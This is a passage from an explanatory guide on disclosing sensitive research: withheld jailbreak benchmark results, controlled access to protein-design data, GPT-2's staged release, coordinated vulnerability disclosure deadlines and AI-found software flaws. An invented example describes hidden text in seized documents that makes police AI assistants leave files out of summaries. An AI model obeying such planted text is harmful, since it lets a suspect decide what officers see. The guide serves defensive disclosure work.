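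The benchmark covers 11 kinds of harm, such as violent crime and weapons of mass harm, so a full table of results by model and harm would have 88 cells. MLCommons published each model's overall result and the result for each harm across all the models, but none of the 88 cells. It treated the results for types of attack the same way. It also withheld the exact prompts, the names of the individual jailbreaks and the code, which it keeps for authorised auditors and researchers.

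Two rules guided these choices. Because nobody can recall a published result, MLCommons treated every decision to publish as irreversible. It also judged each item by its worst realistic harm and not by the harm it would typically do. For each kind of harm, the team considered:

- how severe and widespread the harm could be, and whether anyone could undo it
- whether the content has any lawful use
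- whether attackers lack information or physical materials
- how skilled the people likely to act on it are

The word "realistic" is important in the second rule because almost any finding could lead to disaster given enough coincidences, and a team that took every such possibility seriously would publish nothing. The question about information and materials helps limit the rule, since instructions are of little use to someone who can't get the materials to follow them.

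The rules depend on more than how shocking a subject is, and they led to different plans for the two most sensitive ones. For weapons of mass harm, where attackers are held back by a lack of specialised knowledge, MLCommons doesn't expect ever to publish anything more detailed than the combined result for all models. It examined child sexual exploitation just as closely, because such content has no lawful use. But child-safety experts said that results for each model would help the organisations that fight this abuse, so MLCommons expects to publish them in later versions.

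MLCommons didn't publish the results this time because they weren't accurate enough. A member organisation had suggested publishing such sensitive results only with margins of error, and MLCommons agreed. The benchmark has only 24 basic prompts for each kind of harm. If a model answered 5 of 24 unsafely, its true rate of unsafe answers could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 40%. Repeating the same 24 prompts with different jailbreaks adds some information, but less than new prompts would. The program that grades the answers also makes more errors than MLCommons considers acceptable, and it labels answers only as safe or unsafe, with no measure of how uncertain each label is.

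The published totals mostly protect the 88 cells, because they provide only 18 independent facts, far too few to calculate every cell. A very low total reveals more. If only 1% of answers on one kind of harm were unsafe across eight models, no single model could have exceeded 8%. The next version poses a greater risk. If MLCommons kept the same prompts, added a ninth model and published new totals, anyone could calculate the ninth model's result for each kind of harm by multiplying the new rate by nine and subtracting eight times the old rate. Changing the prompts or adding several models at once would prevent this.

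Withholding the cells can't protect these models for long, because an attacker can download them and run tests at home, but it avoids publishing a ready-made guide to which model to download for which crime. The case for hiding the prompts is stronger, partly because a developer who had the exact prompts could train a model to pass the test without making it any safer. The jailbreaks are not new to attackers, since MLCommons took them from published research and user reports.

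Outsiders can check the work only if they have access to it, and by publication one member organisation had reviewed the attack code. A review by a consortium member is a weaker check than one by a university or auditor with no stake in the benchmark. Several authors also work for companies that build AI models, which is another good reason to invite an outside reviewer.

### Open tools and guarded data

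DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge and a 2025 *Science* study of protein design took opposite approaches to dangerous material, and both were probably right.

The rules of the AI Cyber Challenge required the finalists to release their systems as open source. They released four of the seven when DARPA announced the winners in August 2025, and the other three later. An attacker can use the part that finds flaws without the part that repairs them, and the systems were cheap to run, averaging about $152 per task in the final. But the maintainers of thousands of software projects, many of them volunteers, need these systems. No office could vet them all, and one that tried would mostly exclude the defenders with the least time for paperwork.

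DARPA released the tool openly but delayed publishing its most dangerous output, the 18 unplanted flaws, which went first to the people who maintain the affected software. DARPA and ARPA-H, the US agency for advanced health research, also offered $1.4 million in further prizes to teams that got their systems working in software for critical infrastructure. Without such funding, released code often sits unused until it no longer runs.

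Companies that make DNA to order use screening programs to catch orders for dangerous sequences, such as the gene for a toxin. In the *Science* study, Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and colleagues used freely available AI tools to redesign 72 harmful proteins into more than 70,000 variants. They worked only on computers and made none of the proteins. The screening programs missed many of the variants, so the researchers helped the developers improve the programs. The improved programs caught, on average, about 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to work like the originals.

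The paper openly describes the weakness, the method in outline and the improvement. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva, holds the variants and the most sensitive code. Applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and why they want the material, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. Approved applicants sign an agreement before they receive anything. IBBIS divides the material into tiers by how dangerous it is, so a person who needs only a summary doesn't get the sequences. The terms also allow IBBIS to lift the restrictions later, and another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes.

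Controlled access works here because few people have a legitimate need for the sequences, mostly developers of screening software, DNA companies and biosecurity researchers, and a committee can find out who they are. The remedy also reaches everyone through a handful of programs, so thousands of defenders don't need the data themselves. In software, the defenders are too numerous and scattered for controlled access to work. A team choosing between the two models can start by listing who would need the material to protect someone, then asking whether a small committee could identify them.

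A publicly funded project would find controlled access harder to fund. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to look after the data indefinitely, whereas a research grant usually ends after three or four years. If nobody pays for the committee after that, the data will stay secret permanently or, if someone leaves the files on an unguarded server, become fully public. A project that plans to use controlled access should name the host in its proposal and request money to cover the cost.

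Gatekeepers can also favour famous institutions, or refuse applicants who might embarrass the authors. Publishing the number of requests, approvals and refusals, and the average waiting time, would make such bias easier to spot. There may be few applicants in any case. In a pilot for *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, one person read ten papers on AI alignment and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attack on its main claim. Ten papers are too few for a precise estimate, but they suggest that a team shouldn't count on strangers to come forward. The team can invite a named group to check the results and pay them for their time.

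### GPT-2, a staged release from 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI described GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. OpenAI at first released only a version with 124 million parameters because it feared that people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce spam and abuse. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

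By then OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but its partners had found that misuse was possible. Readers in a Cornell University survey rated the full model's texts as fairly credible, though only slightly more so than the previous version's. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that someone could adapt the model to write extremist propaganda.

Some critics thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger to attract publicity. Others objected that the delay shut out academics with small budgets, while a government or large company could simply build its own. Two students at Brown University made a copy with only about $50,000 of cloud computing, which supported the second objection.

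The lack of observed misuse doesn't show who was right, because propagandists had little reason to try a new tool within nine months and much machine-written text would have gone unnoticed. It also doesn't show that the staged release worked, because nobody knows what would have happened if OpenAI had released the full model in February. OpenAI was early rather than wrong about the danger. From 2024, it reported that covert propaganda campaigns were using its later, far stronger models.

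OpenAI could not reverse any stage of GPT-2's release, because people could keep the files. Developers of the strongest models now usually keep the model on their own computers and decide who may use it, so they can close an account or withdraw the model if they see misuse. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic had held back the public release of its Mythos Preview model because it could quickly find and exploit critical security flaws. OpenAI chose tiered access for its GPT-5.4-Cyber model, and both companies were working to give federal agencies access.

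A university project can copy this only if someone pays to host its model after the grant ends. If the project has to hand over the model files instead, it should treat each stage as final. Either way, the stages are of little use unless the team decides beforehand what to look for between them, who will look, and how much misuse would stop the next stage.

### Three versions of the baggage-screening results

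The invented baggage-screening project now has enough results to divide among its readers. The partners have found that more varied training data would raise the 61% detection rate for the weak arrangement, so the fault lies in the prototype and not in scanners that airports already use. They prepare three versions:

| Subject | Public version | Restricted version (SEN) | Classified version |
|---|---|---|---|
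| Detection | The 94% average and, if the granting authority approves, the 61% | Rates for every type of object and arrangement | Nothing |
| The weak arrangement | That one exists, and that the manufacturer is repairing the fault | What it is, how the team found it and the plan for retraining | Nothing, unless scanners in use turn out to share the fault |
| False alarms | How many harmless bags the model flags, and what causes most errors | The alarm settings | Nothing |
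| Model and data | The method for generating artificial scans, and scans of harmless bags | The trained model, and scans with weapons and imitation explosives | Nothing |
| Screening staff | The general finding that some staff rely too heavily on the software | Details for each airport | Nothing |
| Threats | That the team tested realistic threats | The airports' checkpoint requirements | Scenarios based on real incidents (RESTRICTED) |
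| Scanners in use | Nothing | Nothing | Their weaknesses (CONFIDENTIAL) |

The public version also carries a notice in which the partners explain that they have withheld detailed detection rates and the conditions under which the model does worst, because this information would help someone evade it. They say they will reconsider after the manufacturer has retrained the model. The notice names the national aviation authority, which has the restricted version and can confirm that the public figures agree with it. This gives passengers and journalists an independent check on the 94%, which most summaries of restricted research don't offer.

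The manufacturer and both airports get the full restricted version because they are project partners. Only authorised or cleared people get the classified version.

### Can readers put the pieces back together?

A public document that is harmless alone may help reveal a secret when someone reads it alongside the others. The partners therefore need to test the documents together, especially in four combinations.

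The first risk is that readers may be able to identify which arrangement the 61% refers to. To show how reliable the figure is, the final report states that it is based on 100 scans. The project's data management plan, public since the first year, describes a test set of 2,000 scans and lists how many show each arrangement. If only one arrangement has exactly 100, any reader can identify it. Giving a margin of error instead doesn't help, because a reader can calculate the number of scans from it. It would have been better if the plan had given only the total, but since it is already public, the final report can say that the figure is based on between 50 and 150 scans. If six arrangements fall in that range, a reader has a one-in-six chance of guessing correctly.

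Successive averages can also reveal a withheld figure. Suppose the authority refuses to release the 61%. An earlier conference paper reported a detection rate of 95.7% on 1,900 scans, before the team had tested the weak arrangement. The final report gives 94.0% on 2,000. The model therefore caught about 1,818 items in the first 1,900 scans and about 1,880 in all 2,000, so it caught about 62 of the 100 new ones. Allowing for rounding, the hidden rate must be between about 60% and 64%.

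If both publications had rounded to whole percentages, 96% and 94%, the hidden rate could be anywhere from about 37% to 75%. Ordinary readers lose almost nothing from rounding, so the partners should round their figures from the first paper onward. They should also not say which scans they added between the two tests, because that would identify the arrangement.

The staff study is hard to anonymize because the employees who almost stopped checking cleared bags all work at one airport. The project's website names two airports, so if the study mentioned "one airport", an attacker would have an even chance of picking the right one. The partners can combine the results for both and publish them after the airport has corrected the practice. They also need to avoid listing the airports separately in the false-alarm report, since a large difference between them could reveal where staff behave differently.

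The last risk, that someone trains a substitute for the restricted model on artificial scans, is harder to judge by reading. The partners can ask a capable outsider to try it in two weeks using only the public material. The outsider hands over a ranked list of suspected weak arrangements, and a partner compares it with the restricted report without telling the outsider whether any guess was right. If the method covers 20 arrangements, a random list would have the true one in its top three 15% of the time, so one such result could be luck. Three outsiders guessing at random and working separately would all have it in their top three only about 0.3% of the time.

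In that case, deleting the 61% figure from the final report would protect very little, because readers can already use the published method to find the weakness. The partners could remove the relevant option from later versions of the code, but earlier copies would still circulate. It would be more useful to have the manufacturer retrain the model before any airport buys it. If the partners had run the test before publishing the method, they could have asked to delay that deliverable instead.

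The outsider should also search the places that authors forget, such as conference slides, thesis abstracts, job advertisements and old versions of the code. An AI model can help connect the information, and since all of it is public, using a commercial chatbot breaks no restriction. But the chatbot may then produce the secret, so the outsider shouldn't ask it to confirm a guess that came from inside the project. The partners need to repeat the test before each new publication, because a later paper may supply the missing piece.

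## Warning those who can fix the problem before publishing

The baggage-screening partners could tell the manufacturer about the weak arrangement at once because it was a member of their consortium. A team that finds a flaw in someone else's product has to approach the vendor, the company that supplies it, which may not want to hear about the flaw. Under coordinated disclosure, the team first tells those who can fix the flaw and publishes after an agreed delay. This gives the vendor time to make a repair and a reason to start before the publication date.

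### The steps

The team first reproduces the flaw on its own accounts, using data it created, and records the product version and the exact inputs. An AI system can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a single screenshot may show a fluke. The team should also count how often the attack works, because a vendor can check a claim such as 17 successes in 20 attempts.

Next, the team looks for the right contact. Many companies name one in a security.txt file on their website or run a bug bounty, a programme that pays for valid reports. If there is no contact, a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) can often pass the report on.

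A good report describes what an attacker could do, how to reproduce the attack and which versions have the flaw, and proposes a publication date. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, a person normally confirms each flaw before the company reports it. The company also labels reports that originated with AI and includes a possible fix when it has one.

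Publicly funded teams may need permission before warning a vendor about a flaw, because the warning is itself a disclosure. The approval rules for security-restricted Horizon Europe results and for US defence contracts can apply to warnings too, and the flaw stays open while the team waits for approval. A team that plans to test commercial products should therefore get permission, before testing starts, to warn the makers about any flaws it finds.

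Once the vendor has confirmed the flaw, the team and the vendor agree on a publication date. Before publishing, the team tests the fix with variations of the attack, because the vendor may have blocked only the exact words in the report. The team then publishes an advisory that tells users which versions have the flaw and what to do. It can publish the technical details later.

### How long to wait

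For years, 90 days was a common disclosure deadline. In November 2026, two prominent finders of security flaws announced shorter ones. Silvanovich (2026) set out new rules for Project Zero, Google's vulnerability research team, in *Policy and Disclosure*. Anthropic published *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) three days later.

| | Project Zero | Anthropic |
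|---|---|---|
| Limit in late 2026 | 90 days | 90 days |
| New limit | 60 days from 2 February 2027; 30 days from 3 January 2028 | From 1 January 2027, 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 for others |
| Extension | Only in rare cases | 14 days if the vendor is making progress; more for unusually complex repairs |
| If attackers already use the flaw | Google's separate policy applies | 7 days, with a possible 7 more |
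| Wait after a patch | None beyond the limit | Usually 30 days before full technical details |

Both organisations argue that keeping a flaw secret for a long time made sense only while nobody else was likely to find it. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and attackers have similar tools.

Silvanovich and Anthropic disagree about whether to keep waiting once a patch is out. Silvanovich argues that attackers with AI can work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so further silence mainly gives users a false sense of secrecy. Anthropic still waits so that users have time to install the patch. A university team loses little by waiting too, as long as it publishes the advisory at once and delays only the working attack.

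They also treat severity differently. Anthropic allows less time for worse flaws, while Silvanovich points out that severity affects how much harm a flaw does but not how likely attackers are to find it.

Before changing its rules, Project Zero consulted the vendors it reports to most often. They objected that suddenly shortening the deadline would expose users to unrepaired flaws, that companies would repair flaws with a deadline before worse ones without one, and that a company with no hope of meeting the deadline might stop trying. Project Zero responded by shortening the deadline in stages. That gives vendors time to prepare, but they could still put flaws with a deadline ahead of worse ones. Project Zero hopes that vendors will eventually repair every reported flaw quickly, which would remove the need to choose which to repair first.

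Some repairs take longer, whatever the policy. Operators of power stations can't install a patch overnight, and fixing a flaw in an internet standard may require many organisations to agree on a new text. Project Zero has made exceptions for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors. Neither company's rules bind a university, which can choose its own time limit but should state it in the first report.

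### What is different about AI

An AI flaw often affects several vendors because they build on the same model or standard. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is an open standard for connecting AI assistants to other computer systems. Matthews (2026) reports in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* that the security firm Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software built around it. Fixes existed for five flaws that the firm had made public, but not for many of those it had reported privately.

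When several vendors' products share a flaw, the first vendor to release a patch may reveal the flaw to attackers, who can then try it on the others. Releasing all the patches together helps, but customers of the fastest vendor then have to wait for the slowest. Each additional vendor that knows about the flaw also makes a leak more likely.

Researchers may not know whom to tell. If a police force's chatbot reveals case files, the fault could lie with the company that built the chatbot or with the one that supplied its model. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), a University of Edinburgh study, examined how 264 AI vendors handle reports. It recommends that companies selling AI applications either forward reports to the model's supplier or tell researchers which model they use.

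The Edinburgh team took the vendors from product lists by Gartner, a market research firm, and searched for each vendor's reporting rules on its website, on bug bounty platforms and through search engines. They found 168 documents. Of the 264 vendors, 40% paid for valid reports, 16% accepted reports without paying, 8% gave only a contact address, and 36% had no channel at all. Only 48 vendors, or 18%, mentioned AI flaws. The researchers then counted how often these vendors accepted or excluded particular types:

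| Type of flaw | Times accepted | Times excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by studying its answers) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (planting instructions in text the model reads) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements by the model) | 1 | 6 |

These counts are small, and a vendor whose policy doesn't mention AI may still accept a report. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, had patched a prompt injection even though its policy didn't cover AI flaws. The policies also date from August 2025 or earlier. A team should therefore check the current version and report a serious flaw even if the policy doesn't invite such reports.

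Seven vendors excluded some problems as expected behaviour. They have a reasonable argument for excluding many jailbreaks. Google notes that a jailbreak affects only the session of the user who attempts it. Nobody expects a spell-checker to refuse to correct an abusive letter, either. But the Edinburgh team also linked 320 publicly reported AI incidents to these vendors, and 41% involved discrimination, toxic content or misinformation. Only about 5% of vendors accepted reports on such problems. News coverage probably inflates the 41% figure, since security flaws that are quietly repaired seldom become public incidents.

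A vendor is more likely to accept a report that names the security rule the attack breaks. Under policies that defined flaws this way, for example as access to another customer's data, 29 of 32 were accepted. A team should therefore write first that a stranger can read case files, and then that the method is a prompt injection. If the vendor still calls this expected behaviour, the team has no fix to wait for and can publish at its deadline, but it must still decide how much attack detail to include.

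Other AI flaws can't be fully fixed. OpenAI's policy excludes some model problems because the company can't fix them directly, and Google thinks it may be infeasible to prevent jailbreaks completely. A vendor can retrain the model or filter its inputs, but this may only reduce an attack's success rate from, say, 80% to 5%. The team should then publish the remaining success rate and tell users how to protect themselves. Similarly, Project Zero will still track whether software flaws are fixed, but its publication dates no longer depend on that.

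### When AI finds flaws faster than people repair them

By 13 November 2026, the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 software vulnerabilities published that year, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had counted 97,664, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of what the firm is seeing to AI-assisted searching.

VulnCheck estimates that attackers use only about 1.4% of these flaws. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports that additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose by 37% while published flaws rose by 105%. Cisco's Talos researchers, who made the comparison, expect the surge to level off once AI has worked through old code. Until then, the people who repair software have to find the few dangerous flaws among many harmless ones.

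Anthropic (2026) publishes figures showing where reports get stuck after its Claude models find flaws in open-source software. Volunteers maintain much of this software.

| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by AI | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
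| Patched | 629 |

The first bottleneck is human review. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without having the outside firms check them, partly because some maintainers had asked for every report. The second bottleneck is repair, since maintainers had patched only about 12% of the reported flaws.

Anthropic also keeps a public ledger of every finding it has reported or plans to report. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives VulnCheck's breakdown of its 7,349 entries: 217 fixed, 4,866 reported but not marked as fixed, 193 not yet reported, 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn. An entry identifies its project only after the disclosure period ends, which may explain why the ledger shows fewer fixes than the 629 in the table.

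VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is too harsh when it contrasts the 15 fixes the ledger gained from early September to November with the nearly 12,000 findings Anthropic added. Maintainers can't repair flaws nobody has told them about, and Anthropic's own count of patches rose by 208 over the same period, from the 421 that Garrity (2026) noted in September in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) adds that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft find and patch in their own products. But the backlog is real even by Anthropic's higher count, because the ledger gained about 2,800 reports in those weeks.

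Some reports also waste maintainers' time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 that curl had published by early November, 19 described no vulnerability, six were of low severity and nine awaited assessment. VulnCheck links these reports to OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that sends findings without human review, so they are little guide to the 94% that outside firms confirmed. Severity ratings are another weak point. Garrity found that, where both had rated a finding, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high and maintainers only 51.3%. Under Anthropic's new limits, the severity rating determines whether a maintainer gets 30 days or 45, though the company usually accepts the maintainer's view.

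In May, Anthropic said serious flaws took two weeks to repair on average. But maintainers had patched only 75 of 530 such flaws by then, and the average presumably leaves out those still waiting, so a 30-day limit may be less generous than the average suggests. Some maintainers had asked the company to slow down. A deadline can persuade a company to spend more on repairs, but volunteers have limited free time. Anthropic therefore tries to agree on a pace before it sends many reports to one project. A university team with hundreds of AI findings should also agree on a pace, confirm each finding, report the worst first and include a tested repair. The systems from DARPA's competition can help with the repairs.

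### Who has a legal duty to report

Researchers who find a flaw in someone else's product usually have no legal duty to report it, unless their grant or contract creates one. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had such a duty under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, but only when attackers are already using a flaw or a severe incident has affected a product's security. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, the manufacturer must send:

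- an early warning within 24 hours of learning about it
- a full notification within 72 hours
- a final report within 14 days after a remedy is available for an exploited flaw, or within a month for a severe incident

The manufacturer sends these reports through a single online platform, which notifies the national CSIRT and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The reporting duty also covers older products still on sale and faults in components from other companies, as NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* explains. Most of the Act's other rules apply from December 2027, when manufacturers will also need a policy for coordinated disclosure.

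ComplexDiscovery quotes the Act's definition of an exploited flaw, which requires "reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it". A researcher's own test therefore doesn't start the 24-hour clock, however serious the result. The Act covers only products supplied commercially, so most research prototypes fall outside it. AI services that run entirely on the vendor's servers may also fall outside it. If the baggage manufacturer sells the finished scanner software in the EU, the duty will apply to the manufacturer, and the universities should pass on any evidence of an attack immediately.

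The EU's NIS2 directive requires each member state to appoint a computer security incident response team (CSIRT) to coordinate disclosure. The team helps researchers find the right contact, negotiates disclosure dates and handles flaws that affect several vendors. Researchers may ask to stay anonymous. In the United States, a 2020 directive ordered federal civilian agencies to publish rules for reporting flaws in their systems. Neither directive obliges a vendor to accept the researcher's publication date.

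### What the researcher risks

Researchers who test a system without permission can break the law even if they are trying to protect its users. In the United States, the main risk is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits unauthorised access to computers. The Justice Department has told its prosecutors to decline cases against good-faith security research, but researchers can't enforce that policy in court, and it doesn't stop a company from suing. A separate exemption in US copyright rules lets people get around a product's digital locks for research, but it doesn't protect them under other laws.

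Many researchers therefore look for a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or prosecute researchers for good-faith work. Piao and colleagues found one in 67% of the vendor policies that mentioned AI, compared with 18% of the others. The promise binds only the vendor that makes it, so a team testing products from three vendors needs one from each. The team should save a copy of each policy before it starts, because a vendor can change the text later.

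Disclose.io, which campaigns for legal protection of security research, analysed ten bills on advanced AI in seven US states in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026). Four of the bills are already law. The bills require large AI developers to plan for catastrophic risks, including cyberattacks. Disclose.io found that none of them regulates security researchers or contains a safe harbour for them.

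Disclose.io infers that developers will respond by refusing more requests that look like hacking, even from people with permission to test a system. Michigan's bill, for example, covers attacks "assisted by a foundation model" (a large general-purpose AI model), whether or not the system's owner agreed to them. This provision concerns only attacks that cause more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, but Disclose.io argues that developers can't wait for a disaster and will restrict any ability that might lead to one. That is plausible, but developers already refused such requests before the bills existed, so it will be hard to tell how many refusals the laws cause.

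Connecticut's law comes closest to a solution because its definition of a cyberattack requires access without permission. Disclose.io wants other states to copy it and to add that nothing in their laws requires developers to block authorised research. The added sentence would give a developer's lawyers something to cite when an auditor asks why the model helps with hacking, even if, as lawmakers may answer, the bills don't require such blocking anyway. Because the sentence would not help developers tell an authorised tester from someone who lies about having permission, Disclose.io also asks them to publish how they vet researchers, so that people without a well-known employer can qualify.

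### An invented flaw in three products

In an invented example, a university team with a public grant tests AI assistants that summarise seized files for police. It finds that a suspect can hide text in a document that makes the assistant leave the document out of its summary. Products from three vendors have the flaw. The team decides to wait no more than 45 days before publishing because a complete repair may be impossible.

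| Date in 2027 | What happens |
|---|---|
| 11 January | The team reproduces the flaw with documents it wrote itself. The attack works in at least 16 of 20 attempts on each product. |
| 18 January | The team reports the flaw to all three vendors and proposes to publish on 4 March. |
| 20 January | Vendor A confirms the flaw. |
| 25 January | Vendor B calls it expected behaviour. The team replies that a suspect can now decide what an officer sees, and B accepts the report four days later. |
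| 2 February | Vendor C has not answered for 15 days, so the team asks the national CSIRT to contact it. |
| 12 February | A releases a patch that removes white text. The team finds that tiny text still works. |
| 22 February | A's second patch reduces the attack to 2 successes in 100 attempts. |
| 23 February | C is still silent. Since A's patch may reveal the flaw, the CSIRT privately warns police forces that use C's product to check every file missing from a summary. |
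| 1 March | B shows the team a nearly finished patch and asks for more time. The team moves publication to 18 March. |
| 18 March | B releases its patch. The team publishes an advisory that names all three products, the remaining success rates and the precaution for C's users. |
| 19 April | The team publishes its paper without the hidden texts, which still work on C's product. |

The team won't give Vendor C more time because it hasn't replied, since any company could then prevent publication by ignoring its email. The CSIRT may also not know all of Vendor C's customers, and only a public advisory can reach the rest. The team shares the hidden texts only with researchers it has vetted, and will reconsider in July whether to publish them.

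Evidence of a real attack would change the dates. Suppose vendor A, which sells its product in the EU, learns at noon on 10 February that a suspect has used the trick. A must send an early warning by noon on 11 February and a full notification by noon on 13 February. If the patch of 22 February counts as the remedy, the final report is due by 8 March. The team would also bring its advisory forward to 17 February, when A will have only a partial repair and B and C will have none. That advisory should tell police to check for missing files, but it should not explain how the suspect hid them.

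## When a government asks for a finding to be held back

When researchers report a flaw to a vendor, they set the publication date themselves, and the vendor can only ask for more time. A government may ask researchers to keep a finding secret indefinitely, and may refuse to explain why because its reasons are also secret. Cryptography, the mathematics of protecting data with codes, has the longest history of such requests because spies, banks and ordinary phone users depend on the same methods.

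### The NSA and the academics

Until the 1970s, governments did nearly all serious work on codes, and did it in secret. In the United States, this was the job of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never met agree on a secret over an open line. Researchers at MIT followed in 1977 with RSA, a practical system still widely used.

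That July an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to a professional society of engineers to warn that its autumn conference might break arms export law. He wrote as a private citizen, but the letter frightened people. Hellman presented two students' papers himself on the advice of Stanford's lawyers. The MIT team stopped mailing out copies of its paper until its own lawyers had cleared it. In 1978 the government put a secrecy order on a patent application for an encryption device by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin. The order made it a crime for him to discuss the invention. The government lifted it within two months, after public protests.

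The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then asked for talks. The American Council on Education, which represents universities, convened a study group, and in February 1981 the group recommended a trial of voluntary pre-publication review:

1. An author would send a manuscript on cryptography to the NSA before publishing it.
2. The NSA would read it promptly and could ask for changes or for silence, explaining its reasons as far as secrecy allowed.
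3. If the two sides disagreed, a committee of five would give its opinion. The NSA's director would choose two members, and the president's science adviser would choose three from a list supplied by the National Academy of Sciences.
4. The author would make the final decision.

Davida sat on the study group and dissented. He argued that the NSA had not shown that open research did any harm, and that review would discourage people from entering a field whose results businesses and citizens needed.

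Some researchers sent in their papers and others refused. The NSA seldom asked for changes, which is probably why the scheme caused so little trouble. In 1982 Inman, by then at the CIA, suggested similar reviews for other fields, including computing, and the National Academies panel under Dale Corson took up the question. The cryptography scheme stayed voluntary, and authors gradually stopped using it as the field grew and spread abroad. In 1989 Xerox agreed, at the NSA's request, not to publish a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle. Someone who had a copy passed it to the activist John Gilmore, who posted it online.

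An earlier, less public request kept a finding secret for much longer. In 1974, IBM engineers designing a cipher that became a US standard discovered a powerful way to attack ciphers by comparing the encrypted forms of pairs of similar messages. They strengthened their own design and, after talks with the NSA, told nobody why. Two Israeli academics, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, rediscovered the method and published it around 1990. The secrecy preserved an American advantage for some 16 years without harming users of IBM's cipher, but it harmed people who designed other ciphers without knowing what to defend against. For example, the method broke FEAL, a Japanese cipher from 1987.

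### How US agencies decide whether to keep a flaw

Governments also find flaws themselves, and may prefer using them to having them repaired. US agencies have had a written procedure for this choice, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, since 2010. Under the charter the White House published in 2017, an agency that finds or buys a new flaw submits it to a secretariat and recommends disclosure or secrecy. Other agencies have five working days to object. If they can't agree, a board drawn from about ten departments and agencies decides, by majority vote if necessary. It considers how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how useful the flaw is for intelligence and police work. If the board chooses disclosure, the government should normally tell the vendor within seven working days. If it chooses secrecy, it reconsiders the decision every year.

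In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) thinks the process favours secrecy, and several features of the process support that view. The NSA, which uses such flaws, runs the secretariat. No member represents the public, and an agency can keep a flaw out of the normal process if it obtained the flaw under a non-disclosure agreement.

The published figures are inconclusive. The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed about 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review, but not how serious the other 9% were or how long it had used the 91% before disclosing them. The first official count, for 2023, included 39 disclosures but not the number of flaws withheld. In the best-known case, the NSA exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years, then lost control of its attack code. In 2017, other people used the code to spread the WannaCry ransomware, which disrupted British hospitals.

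The process governs what agencies do with their own knowledge and gives them no power to silence a researcher. The 2010 version exempted flaws found in open, unclassified research with federal money, although the secretariat still had to be told about them. The process also assumes that a vendor can patch the flaw. No single vendor can patch a weakness in a mathematical method used by thousands of products, so telling the people who can fix it is almost the same as making it public.

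### The cryptography findings of late 2026

Most secure internet connections rely on one of two public-key methods, RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography. A large quantum computer could break both, so in 2024 the US standards agency NIST issued post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics, and organisations began to migrate to them. An executive order of June 2026 gave federal agencies until 2035 to finish, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026).

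#### The published research

Two of the new standards rely on lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. On 16 November Anthropic gave several outside cryptographers results about lattices that its unreleased models had found. It also informed the US government. Anthropic published the results on 30 November, and the cryptographers, who call themselves the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), published their own judgement the same day.

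CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) describes a new quantum attack that would matter if someone scaled up the standards in a particular way. Against the current standards, it needs far more computing than older attacks that are already impossible to carry out. Even 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations would be far too few. Anthropic also told the reviewers what it had failed to find, including any better attack using ordinary computers. CIRG advised everyone to continue migrating.

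This is a good model for releasing an alarming result. Readers got an independent opinion along with the claim, and the reviewers had two weeks to form it. Two weeks is too short to show that nobody can improve the attack, and CIRG expects that somebody will.

#### The official statements

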